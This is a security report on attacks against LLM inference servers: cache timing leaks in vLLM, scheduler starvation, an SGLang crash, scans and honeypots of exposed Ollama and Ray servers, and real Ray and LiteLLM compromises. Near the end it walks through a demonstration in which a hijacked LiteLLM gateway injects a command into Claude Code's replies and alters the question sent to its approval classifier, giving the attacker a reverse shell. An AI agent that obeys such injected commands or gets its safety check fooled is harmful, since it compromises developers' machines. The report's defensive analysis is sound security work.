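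The KV cache can also reveal information through timing alone. When a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, vLLM reuses the stored results and produces the first token sooner. An attacker can therefore guess how someone else's prompt begins and check whether the server responds unusually fast. NVD's *CVE-2025-46570* lists vLLM versions before 0.9.0 as affected. Measurements in OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* suggest that very short matches reveal little. The test scored 0.571 for a one-token match, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to the advisory, the method is reliable for longer matches.

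The defence is a salt, a value that a request can include to separate its cached text from other users'. According to vLLM's *prefix caching*, only requests with the same salt can share stored results. Requests don't have to include a salt, so an operator could have the gateway add a different secret one for each customer. This slows the server somewhat if all customers' prompts begin with the same long instructions, because it must compute those instructions separately for each customer. Salting also wouldn't prevent the batch overflow, which doesn't involve the cache.

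### One client that starved eight others

In the slowdown experiment, eight clients used a vLLM server normally while a ninth repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, waiting for each to finish before sending the next.

| Phase | Victims' requests that received a first token | Median wait for that token |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 ms |
| During (47 minutes) | 16 | 18.8 s |
| After | 3,552 | 12.2 ms |

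The paper says the wait grew 1,361-fold but doesn't show how it calculated this. The ratio is about 1,550 using the medians and about 1,150 using the 99th percentiles. Either way, it covers only the 16 requests that received any output. The other requests got nothing, so their users had a complete outage even though the server never crashed or reported an error.

The GPU sat idle between steps because the attacker's request added CPU work at every step and the operating system kept interrupting the engine core, which schedules everyone's requests. Ordinary queueing doesn't explain this, because the GPU stays busy when one long request holds up others.

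A limit on simultaneous requests wouldn't have stopped this attacker, who never had more than one running. The researchers withheld the exact settings, but they describe the attack as "multi-completion", meaning each request asks for several answers to one prompt. A low limit on answers per request might help, though they didn't test one. Operators should also monitor how long customers wait for a first token, because the server would have passed a simple check that it was running.

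### A crash after normal-looking logs

GRIEF found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes and fewer than 200 attempts. It affects servers that offer several adapters for one base model. The schedule contains 53 events and combines four conditions:

- The KV cache is nearly full.
- The prompts have very different lengths.
- Requests for the base model and two adapters arrive together.
- Several requests for one adapter arrive within a few milliseconds.

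SGLang can handle each of these conditions alone, but together they cause the scheduler's list of active adapters to differ from the adapters actually loaded. The scheduler eventually builds an invalid batch, and an assertion stops the process. Until then, the server may answer other requests successfully, so the log shows nothing unusual just before the crash. A developer would struggle to find the cause from that log, but can replay GRIEF's schedule, which crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds.

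NVD's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) appears to describe the same crash, with a severity score of only 2.9. It names the same SGLang version and component, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45663* (2026) credits Zyz3366, who also reported the disputed vLLM flaw. The score is based on ratings of high attack complexity and low harm to availability. It seems too low for a public server with adapters, because one client could send the whole schedule and repeat it after every restart. In late October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-10300* listed no fixed version and no reports of attacks.

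### Comparison with bugs that users report

GRIEF was built to find faults that don't crash a server, so it isn't surprising that they make up a large share of its results. Liu and colleagues studied a broader range of bugs. They took random samples of bug reports closed as of 1 December 2024 from llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM, removed those that weren't engine bugs, and sorted the remaining 929 by symptom and cause. A few bugs had more than one symptom, so the counts below add up to slightly more than 929.

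| Symptom | All stages | While loading or serving a model |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 363 |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 121 |
| A feature fails | 107 | 93 |
| Abnormal performance | 53 | 53 |
| Hang | 35 | 30 |
| Silent internal error | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 932 | 664 |

Symptoms other than crashes account for 35% of the whole sample and 45% (301 of 664) of the stage that includes serving. The second figure is more relevant here because the other stages cover installing the engine and converting models, which an outside client usually cannot influence.

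The researchers identified 28 root causes and assigned them more than 1,000 times. Only 39 of these assignments involved concurrency, and 11 involved cache management. In one concurrency bug, llama.cpp kept a value that controls the randomness of answers in a variable shared by several workers, so the workers could interfere with one another.

These small numbers don't prove that such faults are rare. People readily report a crash, but someone who receives 63 instead of 87 has little reason to suspect that another customer's request caused the error. The sample also excludes unresolved reports and SGLang, and it predates vLLM's switch to its current engine.

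Neither study measures how often these faults occur in production. GRIEF searches for unusual schedules that ordinary customers might almost never produce. Its tests used a single GPU and mostly a very small model. The researchers reasonably argue that faults on such a lightly loaded system show weakness in the engine itself. But a large model spends much longer on the GPU at each step, so extra CPU work might delay its users proportionally less. A deployment spread over several machines could also have faults that tests on a single GPU can't reveal.

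An operator who needs to check a server should run this kind of test on a private copy of the service, with the same model, adapters and settings that customers use. Eight hours without a failure wouldn't prove the server is safe, but if it did fail, the test would give the engine's developers a schedule they could replay.

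## Internet scans and decoy servers

Researchers scan the internet to find out how many real servers strangers can reach, and run decoy servers to learn whether anyone attacks them. Tests on a private copy can show that an engine fails, but they can't answer either of these questions.

### How a scanner recognises a service

A scanner tries to connect to a port at each address. If the connection succeeds, the scanner sends a short request and compares the reply with known patterns. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, is easy to recognise because it normally listens on port 11434 and replies "Ollama is running". vLLM is harder to recognise. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) lists a "Not Found" message on port 8000 as the sign of vLLM, but any FastAPI program can send that message, so the scanner also has to look for the name "vLLM".

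Many researchers don't scan at all. Shodan, Censys and FOFA scan constantly and let people search the results. How much a count proves depends on how far someone followed it up:

- If a port answers, the service is reachable, but it may still demand a key.
- If the service lists its models or answers a prompt without a key, it has no working login.
- To prove that a flaw works, a researcher would have to attack the server, which is usually illegal. A version number is a weaker substitute, because it doesn't show whether the vulnerable feature is on.

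Oligo Security reported "thousands" of open ZeroMQ sockets, which it found by searching for the few bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection. It gives no exact number or scan date. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and the opening bytes don't show whether the receiver unpickles what follows, so the count doesn't measure how many of these sockets are vulnerable.

### Counts of Ollama and vLLM servers

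Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest survey, *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. They searched FOFA for signs of 15 programs and by 20 April 2025 had found 320,102 services, including 155,423 for Ollama and 6,077 for vLLM. Manual checks of samples gave an average false-positive rate of 2.8%. They also sent read-only requests without a key. No single type of request got model information from more than 14.5% of the Ollama servers, so they confirmed a missing login for only a minority.

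These totals count services (combinations of address and port), and one machine can offer many. A single domain, nellasushi.es, accounted for 6,206 entries on two addresses. Only 32,355 of the Ollama entries were on Ollama's usual port, and about 111,600 (72%) were on ports outside the ten most common in the survey. Machines that pose as Ollama on many ports at once would produce this unusual pattern.

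The vLLM figure is even less reliable. The search matched pages with "vLLM" in the title, and 5,775 of the 6,077 results were on port 443, the standard port for encrypted websites, so some could be websites about vLLM. The search could also have missed many real servers, because a plain vLLM server that only returns "Not Found" has no title.

Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) tried to remove decoys from its count of Ollama servers. A one-day snapshot in September 2025 showed Ollama on 21,100 hosts, over half of them in one Amazon network. Over 70% of the Amazon hosts offered 49 or more services each, while no host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, offered more than 26. Real servers rarely run so many unrelated services, so Censys dropped every host with more than 45, which left about 10,600. It then sent two harmless prompts to each remaining host, and 1,500 answered at least one.

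Counts collected over months are much larger. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, found 175,108 hosts over 293 days, but 36% appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 generated most of the activity. Over half the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, including home internet providers. Home IP addresses often change, so one computer may be counted as several hosts.

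Two smaller reports from 2026 give current totals: LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* and insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, which uses a Shodan search.

| Ollama count | Date | Number | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 services | Reachable; no login on a minority |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | 21,100 hosts, or 10,600 without likely decoys | Reachable; 1,500 answered strangers |
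| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 hosts | Reachable at some point |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,000 instances | Reachable |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | About 25,000 hosts | Reachable |

The most reasonable estimate seems to be 10,000 to 25,000 reachable servers at any one time. It is hard to tell whether the number is growing. insecurestack compares its count of 25,000 with the 1,139 that Cisco Talos found on Shodan seven months earlier, in September 2025. Most of that 22-fold difference probably comes from how each group searched, because Censys found 21,100 in the same month as Cisco.

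Ollama accepts only local connections unless someone changes a setting. LeakIX argues that ordinary users will change it to use the model from another machine but won't set up a proxy with a login. It therefore blames Ollama's maintainers for the exposed servers.

### Why counts of Ray servers differ

Reported counts for Ray, the framework that spreads work over a cluster, differ even more. Oligo's researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, give "more than 230,000" exposed servers in one place and "over 200,000" in another, with charts from Shodan. They call this a tenfold increase, but their earlier count was a few thousand, so the increase should be much larger. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* puts the number at over 5,000. It names no scan, and describes the same 5,000 as infected in one sentence and merely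 accessible in another. Hou and colleagues found 365.

Hou and colleagues got the smallest number because they searched for pages containing "Ray Serve", the name of Ray's model-serving component, and so would have missed clusters whose pages don't mention it.

Decoys are the most likely explanation for the largest gap, though nobody has published a Ray count that excludes them. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the servers they counted are decoys and that they confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Shodan listed over 240,000 hosts that appeared to run Confluence, a business wiki, but only about 4,000, or 1.7%, were genuine. For Ray, 5,000 out of 230,000 servers would be 2.2%. Decoys could therefore account for a gap of this size, and a machine that imitates many products would appear in both the Confluence and Ray counts.

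The true number of exposed Ray clusters is probably in the thousands, but the evidence is weak. Each genuine one matters more than an exposed Ollama server, because anyone who can reach a Ray port can usually take full control without logging in.

### Servers that scans miss

A scan from outside can't count servers behind a firewall, which an intruder already on the internal network can still attack. It also reveals little about flaws in which the server makes the connection, as LMDeploy did when a web request caused it to contact a false partner.

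Scans also miss some public servers. Over 25% of the Ollama instances Censys found were not on the usual port, 11434, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them. IPv6, the newer address system, has far too many addresses for a scan to try them all. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* confirmed a single exposed Ollama server on IPv6, but it examined mainly routers and gateways, where few people would run a model.

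### How a decoy records attacks

A decoy server, or honeypot, has no legitimate users, so its owner can treat every connection as suspicious. Simple decoys only imitate a service. *InferD*, for example, sends prepared replies and never runs what visitors send, and a firewall rule stops it from opening outbound connections. A more realistic decoy runs the vulnerable software itself, which lets the owner see more of an attack but is riskier to operate.

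Attackers can recognise a decoy server if it answers in milliseconds when a real model would need seconds, repeats itself, or gets a simple sum wrong. The decoys in *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) pause for 52 to 54 seconds when a visitor asks for a model that isn't in memory. The more elaborate version also does basic arithmetic.

*InferD* expected only a small minority of visitors to test whether a model could reason, but about 60% of the requests to the main text-generation address in *OllamaDrama* were arithmetic questions such as 7 times 8. Many probably came from automated tools checking whether the model worked, and a few busy tools could account for most of them. Even so, a decoy with fixed replies would fail such a check, and the visitor might leave before trying anything more revealing.

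### What visitors to decoys do

Most visitors to decoy servers only gather information. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys for 84 days from June to September 2026 and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, of which 79% asked only for information about the service or its models. *InferD* recorded 24,192 requests in eight weeks, and 71% of its visitors sent a single request and never returned. Zenity Labs counted tens of thousands of similar probes between February and June 2026, none of which tried to exploit a flaw.

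The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). GreyNoise's analysts judged most of these to be reconnaissance, but one campaign tried to exploit SSRF by sending Ollama requests to download models from addresses the attackers controlled. That campaign peaked at 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026).

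Totals like these depend heavily on a few busy machines. In *OllamaDrama*, one address sent up to 63,690 requests to a single decoy, about 22% of everything the study recorded. Totals also vary with the decoy's location. A simple decoy in a commercial cloud received 156,169 requests, while an identical copy on a university network received 47,134. The number of distinct addresses is a better guide to how many people are interested, although one attacker can use many addresses.

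Elzer and colleagues recorded some visitors sending commands to mine cryptocurrency and trying to read password files and cloud credentials. One visitor labelled its requests with CVE numbers, some of which don't exist or belong to unrelated flaws. A decoy records attempted attacks whether or not they could work, so it overstates the danger to a server with current software.

The most capable attack in *InferD*'s records came from three addresses, which sent 601 requests to an imitation of the LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM's feature for testing connections to outside tools can start any program the caller names. The attackers supplied a program that would search the machine for model providers' keys and cloud credentials, then hide them in a list of tools in the server's normal reply. A firewall that blocks outgoing connections wouldn't have stopped the keys from leaving this way. A second version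 of the program appeared three days after the first and also searched Azure and Kubernetes, so someone was still developing it.

The decoy accepted requests from anyone, but only about one in ten of the 3,000 public LiteLLM servers in Shriki's survey would have done the same. Requests that worked on the decoy would therefore probably fail on most public gateways, though an attacker who tried every gateway could still find a few hundred that accept them.

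### From disclosure to first attack

Decoys can also show how soon attackers use a newly published flaw. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) is the original report on LMDeploy's image-link flaw. The security company ran a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy as a decoy and recorded the first attack on 22 April 2026. The often-quoted delay of 12.5 hours depends on which publication starts the clock:

| Event (UTC) | Time before the first attack |
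|---|---|
| Advisory appears in LMDeploy's own repository, 18 April, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| Entry appears in the US vulnerability database, 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| Advisory appears on GitHub's main advisory page, 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig uses the last of these because people can't easily search advisories in individual repositories. That is a fair way to measure how attackers respond to public news, but an operator who followed LMDeploy's repository had three and a half days to update. Sysdig also set up the decoy only after the advisory went live, so it could have missed an earlier attack.

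The attacker sent ten requests in about eight minutes. They tried to reach the cloud metadata service, looked for databases on the same machine, and tested whether the server could contact an outside address. They also tried a command that disconnects LMDeploy's engines from one another, which suggests that a person had studied the software or written a script specifically for it. No exploit code was public at the time, but the advisory named the vulnerable file and the missing check. Sysdig notes that a language model could turn such a description into an attack, but recorded no evidence that this attacker used one.

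This single attack on one decoy can't establish a typical delay, but it shows that a monthly update schedule can be far too slow, even for an engine much less popular than vLLM.

Attackers also return to old flaws. In *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, Toyama (2026), of the security company TXOne, reports 803 attempts to exploit Ray's open job interface in the last quarter of 2025, nearly two years after the flaw received its CVE number. The monthly count rose from 45 in October to 386 in November and was 372 in December. Toyama attributes the rise to several botnets (networks of hijacked machines) that had added the flaw to their automated tools.

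The attack commands Toyama describes support that explanation, but the size of the rise is uncertain. The article calls its source "telemetry" without saying whether that means decoys or customers' security devices, or how many there were. If TXOne added sensors in November, the count would have risen even if the attackers' behaviour hadn't changed. The 803 attempts could also have come from a handful of machines, and it is impossible to tell from the total how many real Ray clusters the attackers broke into.

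## Reports of real compromises

Attackers have broken into real Ray clusters, as researchers confirmed by reading the attackers' commands in the clusters' job records. Such direct evidence is rare for inference software, and most of it concerns Ray and the LiteLLM gateway. An intruder also broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 but, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), got in through software that processes datasets, not through model loading or serving.

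### Ray's open job interface

Ray's dashboard is a web interface for monitoring a cluster and submitting jobs. A job is a web request containing a command, which Ray runs on one of the cluster's machines. For years the dashboard had no login, so anyone who could reach its port could run code with a single request. This vulnerability is CVE-2023-48022, which Oligo Security named ShadowRay.

MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The victims included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals. The attackers opened reverse shells, downloaded a tool that gave them root access, copied password hashes and mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs. Lumelsky and Elbaz, whose company discovered the campaign, report that attackers also stole secrets and data from running AI workloads.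 The number of clusters they entered is unclear because the researchers use "thousands" both for the compromised servers and for all the exposed servers they could find.

A different group, using the name IronErn440, was behind the wave that Oligo reported in November 2025. It worked like this:

1. The attackers sent jobs to many internet addresses. Each job told the machine to contact a website that they monitored, which showed them where the command had run.
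2. When a later command failed, they read the error message in Ray's job log and corrected the command.
3. They asked Ray for a list of the cluster's machines and used its scheduler to run their program on each one. They needed no second flaw to spread.
4. They installed a scheduled task that fetched new instructions from GitLab, a code-hosting site, every 15 minutes.
5. They used the hijacked clusters to look for more open ones.

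The attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency. Their script took about 60% of a cluster's processors, which left enough for the owner's jobs to continue, and disguised the miner as a system process. On one group of A100 GPUs, Ray's dashboard showed 0% use even though something had filled 23.9 GB of GPU memory. The script also killed other criminals' miners. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

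The attackers also took database passwords, including one that gave full control of a production database, and used some clusters to attack websites. Another server had access to a network drive with 240 GB of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the attackers could have read these files, but not that they copied them. Some of the attackers' code was full of explanatory comments, so Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a language model wrote it, which is plausible but hard to prove.

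GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and they moved to GitHub within five days. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours. Removing the accounts had little lasting effect because the clusters were still open.

### Why Ray's developers dispute the flaw

Anyscale, which develops Ray, argues that the job interface exists to run submitted code. Operators are supposed to keep the cluster on a controlled network where everyone who can reach it is allowed to use it. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, still takes this position on Anyscale's behalf and advises operators to make the network boundary as tight as they can.

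Anyscale is right that Ray has to be able to run code, but a login would only restrict who can submit it, and Ray didn't offer one until version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. Because the developers did not consider the behaviour a flaw, there was no repaired version to install, and an operator who applied every update could still have an open cluster.

The new login uses a token, a shared secret that every machine and user of the cluster must hold. Anyscale called secure defaults "the new norm" when it announced the login, but in August 2026 Saglam still described it as something operators had to turn on. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records an attempt to have leaving the login off by default recognised as a vulnerability. The CVE programme withdrew the number, partly because the behaviour fitted Ray's security model and partly because the older CVE number already covered it.

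The defaults have since changed. According to Ray's documentation from November 2026 and Ray's development documentation from the same month, they depend on the version:

| Ray version | Login by default |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | None available |
| From 2.52.0 | Available, but off |
| From 2.59 | On when a script starts a cluster on its own machine; `ray start --head` still starts an open cluster, with a warning, if it finds no token |
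| From 2.61 | On for every cluster unless the operator turns it off |

Operators should check which version of Ray they have, because in any version before 2.61 the command that starts a multi-machine cluster can leave it open. A token gives limited protection because it never expires, Ray sends it unencrypted over HTTP, and anyone who steals it can use the whole cluster.

A second Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, weakens the argument that a controlled network is enough. It let a web page attack Ray on a developer's laptop, even if Ray accepted connections only from that laptop. After the developer opens the page, the attacker changes the page's domain name to point to the laptop, a technique called DNS rebinding. The browser then treats Ray as part of the attacker's website and lets the page's script send Ray a job. To block browsers, Ray rejected requests whose User-Agent header began with "Mozilla",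 but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that header.

Version 2.52.0 fixed this flaw. On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Saglam accepts the listing as accurate but gives no details of the attacks. A token would have stopped the attacks, because the script cannot read it.

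### How a security scanner led to poisoned LiteLLM releases

In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the site from which Python's installer, pip, downloads packages. They didn't need a flaw in LiteLLM's code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, who run the company behind LiteLLM, trace the attack to Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws:

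1. Attackers compromised Trivy. Datadog Security Labs attribute this to a group called TeamPCP, which also attacked the JavaScript package site npm and the security company Checkmarx.
2. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without specifying a version, so it used a compromised one.
3. Every step of the build shared one environment, which held the permanent key for publishing to PyPI. Trivy could therefore read the key, although a scanner has no need to publish anything.
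4. On 24 March the attackers used the key to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52.

The source code on GitHub never changed, so anyone reviewing it there would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) initially described a suspected takeover of a maintainer's account, but the later report and PyPI's report both point to a stolen key.

Both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials, SSH keys and environment variables, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that on Kubernetes the malware in 1.82.8 tried to read every secret in the cluster and install a backdoor on every machine.

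In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway's code and ran only when a program imported that code. Version 1.82.8 also had a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Whenever Python starts, it reads the .pth files in the folder that holds installed packages. These files normally list other folders to search for code, but Python executes any line in them that begins with "import". Every Python program in the same environment therefore ran the malware, even if it never used LiteLLM.

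FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* concludes that installing LiteLLM 1.82.8 was enough to run the malware. Strictly speaking, pip was already running when it wrote the malicious file, so the next Python process to start was probably the first to read it. In an automated build, that process usually starts within seconds.

### The error that exposed the malware

The line in the .pth file started a second Python process to steal the data. That process also read the .pth file at startup and launched another copy, so the number of processes kept growing. The data-stealing code also launched Python. If each process started two more, the total would pass 11,000 after thirteen rounds.

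An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, saw about that many on a laptop. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) gives the sequence. At 10:58 the code editor Cursor installed a tool that depended on LiteLLM. By 11:09 the laptop was so slow that the engineer forced it to restart. The restart interrupted the backdoor's installation and left an empty file. The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate. It first attributed the problem to a runaway copy of itself, and found the malware only at 11:40.

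FutureSearch warned PyPI at 11:58 and the public a few minutes later. Integrity360 (2026) reports that at 12:44 the attackers flooded the public discussion on GitHub with automated comments and used a maintainer's account to close it.

### How long the releases were available

Accounts of how long people could download the malicious versions differ widely:

- LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes.
- FutureSearch's later analysis gives 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25.
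- PyPI's LiteLLM incident report gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.
- NHS Digital (2026), which issues security alerts to England's health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload.

PyPI's number is the most reliable because its staff imposed the quarantine. FutureSearch's record also rules out the shorter times, since the engineer downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If the upload was at 10:39, that report arrived at 11:58, when FutureSearch sent its warning, and the quarantine began at about 13:11.

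The number of downloads also fits PyPI's account. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. Over 40 minutes, the rate would be almost 3,000 downloads a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions together. Over 152 minutes, it would be about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate, which is reasonable if a little under half of installations take the newest version.

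These download figures don't measure the number of victims, because one automated build system can download a package many times and some copies went to people who only wanted to examine the malware. Nobody has published a count of how many machines had credentials stolen.

Operators who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified an exact version of each package. Operators with a lock file, which records the exact versions and checksums an application should install, were also safe. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. A lock file protects an application from this, but not people who install a published library, because pip resolves the library's dependencies again during installation.

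FutureSearch also argues that PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature would have prevented the attack. The feature replaces the permanent key with a short-lived one that only a named build process can obtain. This would have made the stolen key useless, but the attackers already had code running inside the build. They might have found another way to publish from there unless LiteLLM had also separated the scanner from the publishing step. LiteLLM began making both changes after the attack.

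### What attackers did to LiteLLM servers

The second LiteLLM case was an attack on running gateways. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and it starts some of these tools as programs on its own machine. Two endpoints let users test a tool before saving it. A test request could specify the program to start, along with its arguments and environment variables (The Hacker News, 2026). Any user with a valid key could therefore run any command on the gateway's machine. The flaw, CVE-2026-42271, affected versions from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7. The attackers that the *InferD* decoy recorded seem to have used the same feature.

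CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 8 June 2026. CVE Reference's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) reproduces the entry, which describes an attack that any logged-in user could carry out, even one with few privileges.

A week earlier, the security company Horizon3.ai had shown that an attacker might not need a key. *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* reports that the company's researchers used BadHost, the Host header flaw in Starlette, to bypass LiteLLM's key check and then ran a command through the test endpoints. They gave the combination a severity score of 10, compared with 8.7 for the LiteLLM flaw alone.

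People can easily confuse the attacks with the demonstration, because both became public in the same week or so:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Attackers exploited the command flaw | CISA's catalogue entry |
| An attacker could exploit it without a key by using BadHost | Horizon3.ai's test |
| Attackers used BadHost in the attacks CISA knew about | None in the entry |
| Attackers stole particular data or keys | None in the entry |

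ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* lists the two flaws that CISA added at the same time, and BadHost wasn't one of them. Attackers may simply have had keys, or they may have chosen public servers that accepted a default key or required no login, like some in Shriki's survey.

Horizon3.ai's test also showed that an attacker could compromise the gateway without logging in. LiteLLM's Dholakia and Jaff had reported after the March attack that this was impossible, as far as their investigation showed. The combined attack worked on versions going back to 1.74.2, wherever the gateway used a vulnerable version of Starlette and nothing in front of it rejected the false header. Operators need to update both LiteLLM and Starlette. LiteLLM released 1.83.7 on 8 May, almost two weeks before Starlette's maintainer released the repaired library.

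### The cases compared

| Case | Entry point | Attackers' aim | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray clusters, 2023 to 2024 and 2025 | Job interface with no login | Mining, credentials and, in 2025, attacks on other sites | A firewall around the cluster |
| Ray on developers' machines | A web page in the developer's browser | Not published | Ray 2.52.0, or a token in later versions |
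| LiteLLM package | A compromised scanner, then a stolen publishing key | Credentials | For LiteLLM, keeping the key away from the scanner; for users, a lock file |
| LiteLLM server | Endpoints for testing tools | Not published | Version 1.83.7, or a proxy that blocks those endpoints |

Attackers compromised Ray and LiteLLM servers through features designed to start programs. None of these cases involved a malicious model file or a pickled message between engine processes. An operator with limited time should therefore begin by finding every feature that can start programs and checking who can reach it.

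Installing a new version of LiteLLM immediately was dangerous in March, but delaying an update was dangerous in June. PyPI recommends setting installers to ignore any package less than a few days old. A three-day delay would have kept out both malicious releases, because PyPI removed them within hours. But attackers may exploit a widely publicised flaw in less than three days, as they did with Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy, so a company also needs a way to install urgent security fixes without waiting. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular update tools, exempt security updates from the delay by default.

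### Why noisy attacks dominate the reports

Cryptocurrency mining is unusually easy to discover because it slows the owner's jobs and can raise the electricity or cloud bill. Mining services also publish statistics, which let Oligo's researchers see that the attackers' account had risen to first place among more than 100 miners in one pool. Theft of a provider's key is harder to notice because the thief can use a copy from another machine. The owner might notice only when an unexpected bill arrives.

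The two malicious LiteLLM releases stole the same kinds of credentials, but only the second filled the machine with processes, which made it easier to notice. The first, version 1.82.7, had been available for 13 minutes when the second appeared, yet FutureSearch identified the later version first and added 1.82.7 to its warning at 12:30, when many people were already examining the package. If the attackers had stopped at 1.82.7, the theft could have continued for much longer. That version also ran on fewer machines, so people had fewer chances to notice it.

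Differences in detection rates can badly distort the public record of attacks. Suppose attackers mine cryptocurrency on 100 servers and steal keys from another 100. If owners discover half the mining but only 5% of the thefts, there will be 50 known cases of mining and five of theft, even though the attacks were equally common.

Selective reporting distorts the picture further. Security companies write about attacks that their products or scans can find. Oligo, for example, sells software that detects miners and reverse shells. Companies that have a model or a provider's key stolen often have little reason to announce it. CISA's catalogue depends less on publicity, but its entries don't give the number of victims.

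Even miners can go unnoticed for a long time. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the second Ray campaign may have started in September 2024, fourteen months before they reported it. The open interface that the attackers used also gave every visitor access to the cluster's credentials, so an operator who removed the miner and treated the incident as wasted computing power could have overlooked their theft. Anyone who finds a miner on an inference server should assume that someone has also copied the server's credentials.

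## What a compromised server exposes and how the damage can be limited

An intruder who can mine cryptocurrency on an inference server can usually do much more. For a takeover of NVIDIA's Triton server, Wiz lists theft of the model, interception of users' data, altered answers and attacks on other machines in the network. What an intruder can reach depends on the component they control:

| Component | Weights | Conversations | Keys | Power over answers |
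|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | In GPU memory and usually on disk | Those in progress | Whatever is in the environment variables, often including storage keys | Can change them |
| Gateway | None, if the models run elsewhere | Everyone's, including any logs | Every provider's key, database passwords, credentials for outside tools | Can change them for every application |
| Trace server | None, unless it also stores models | Weeks or months of them | Secrets that people pasted into prompts | Only if applications download prompts from it |
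| Ray cluster | Those of every model it runs | Those in progress | Those on every machine | Can change them |

An intruder who compromises the engine or the Ray cluster can also use its GPUs. In vLLM, a single command starts both the web-facing process and the workers, so they normally run under the same account. Someone who breaks in through a web request can therefore usually read the model files too.

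Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Qwen3, so a company that serves one should worry more about its keys and its customers' conversations. For a company that trained its own model, the weights may be the most valuable thing on the server.

### How a gateway can steer a coding agent

In a demonstration published in June 2026, Obsidian Security's researchers used three flaws to take over a LiteLLM gateway's machine from an ordinary user account. The first flaw let users create a key that could reach administrators' functions, because LiteLLM treated a list meant to restrict the key as extra permission. The second let users change their own role to administrator. The third was in a feature for writing content filters in Python, which ran the code without an effective sandbox. LiteLLM 1.83.14-stable, released on 25 April, fixed all three.

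The researchers then added a callback, a piece of code that LiteLLM runs on every request. Callbacks don't appear in the gateway's administration page. The victim was a developer whose copy of Claude Code sent its requests through the gateway, in a mode where a classifier approves each command instead of the developer. The attack went like this:

1. The developer typed "hello", and the gateway forwarded the request to the model.
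2. The callback replaced the model's reply with an instruction to run a command.
3. Claude Code asked the classifier whether the command was safe. This question also went through the gateway, where the callback altered it to make the command look permitted.
4. Claude Code ran the command, which gave the researchers a reverse shell on the developer's machine.
5. The callback removed the evidence from the next request, so the model never received any sign of the false command.

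Training a model to resist malicious instructions doesn't help here, because the attacker doesn't need to persuade the model. The safety check failed because it used the same connection as the reply it was checking. A check that reached the provider by another route would have been harder to fool, and a developer who read each command might have noticed something odd.

Obsidian Security doesn't report any real attack of this kind, but it points out that a company reselling cheap access to other providers' models is in the same position as the compromised gateway and could alter replies without exploiting a flaw. An operator who suspects a break-in should compare the gateway's configuration and code with a clean copy, then replace every key the gateway held.

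### How long it takes to steal a model

The time needed to copy a model over a network is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

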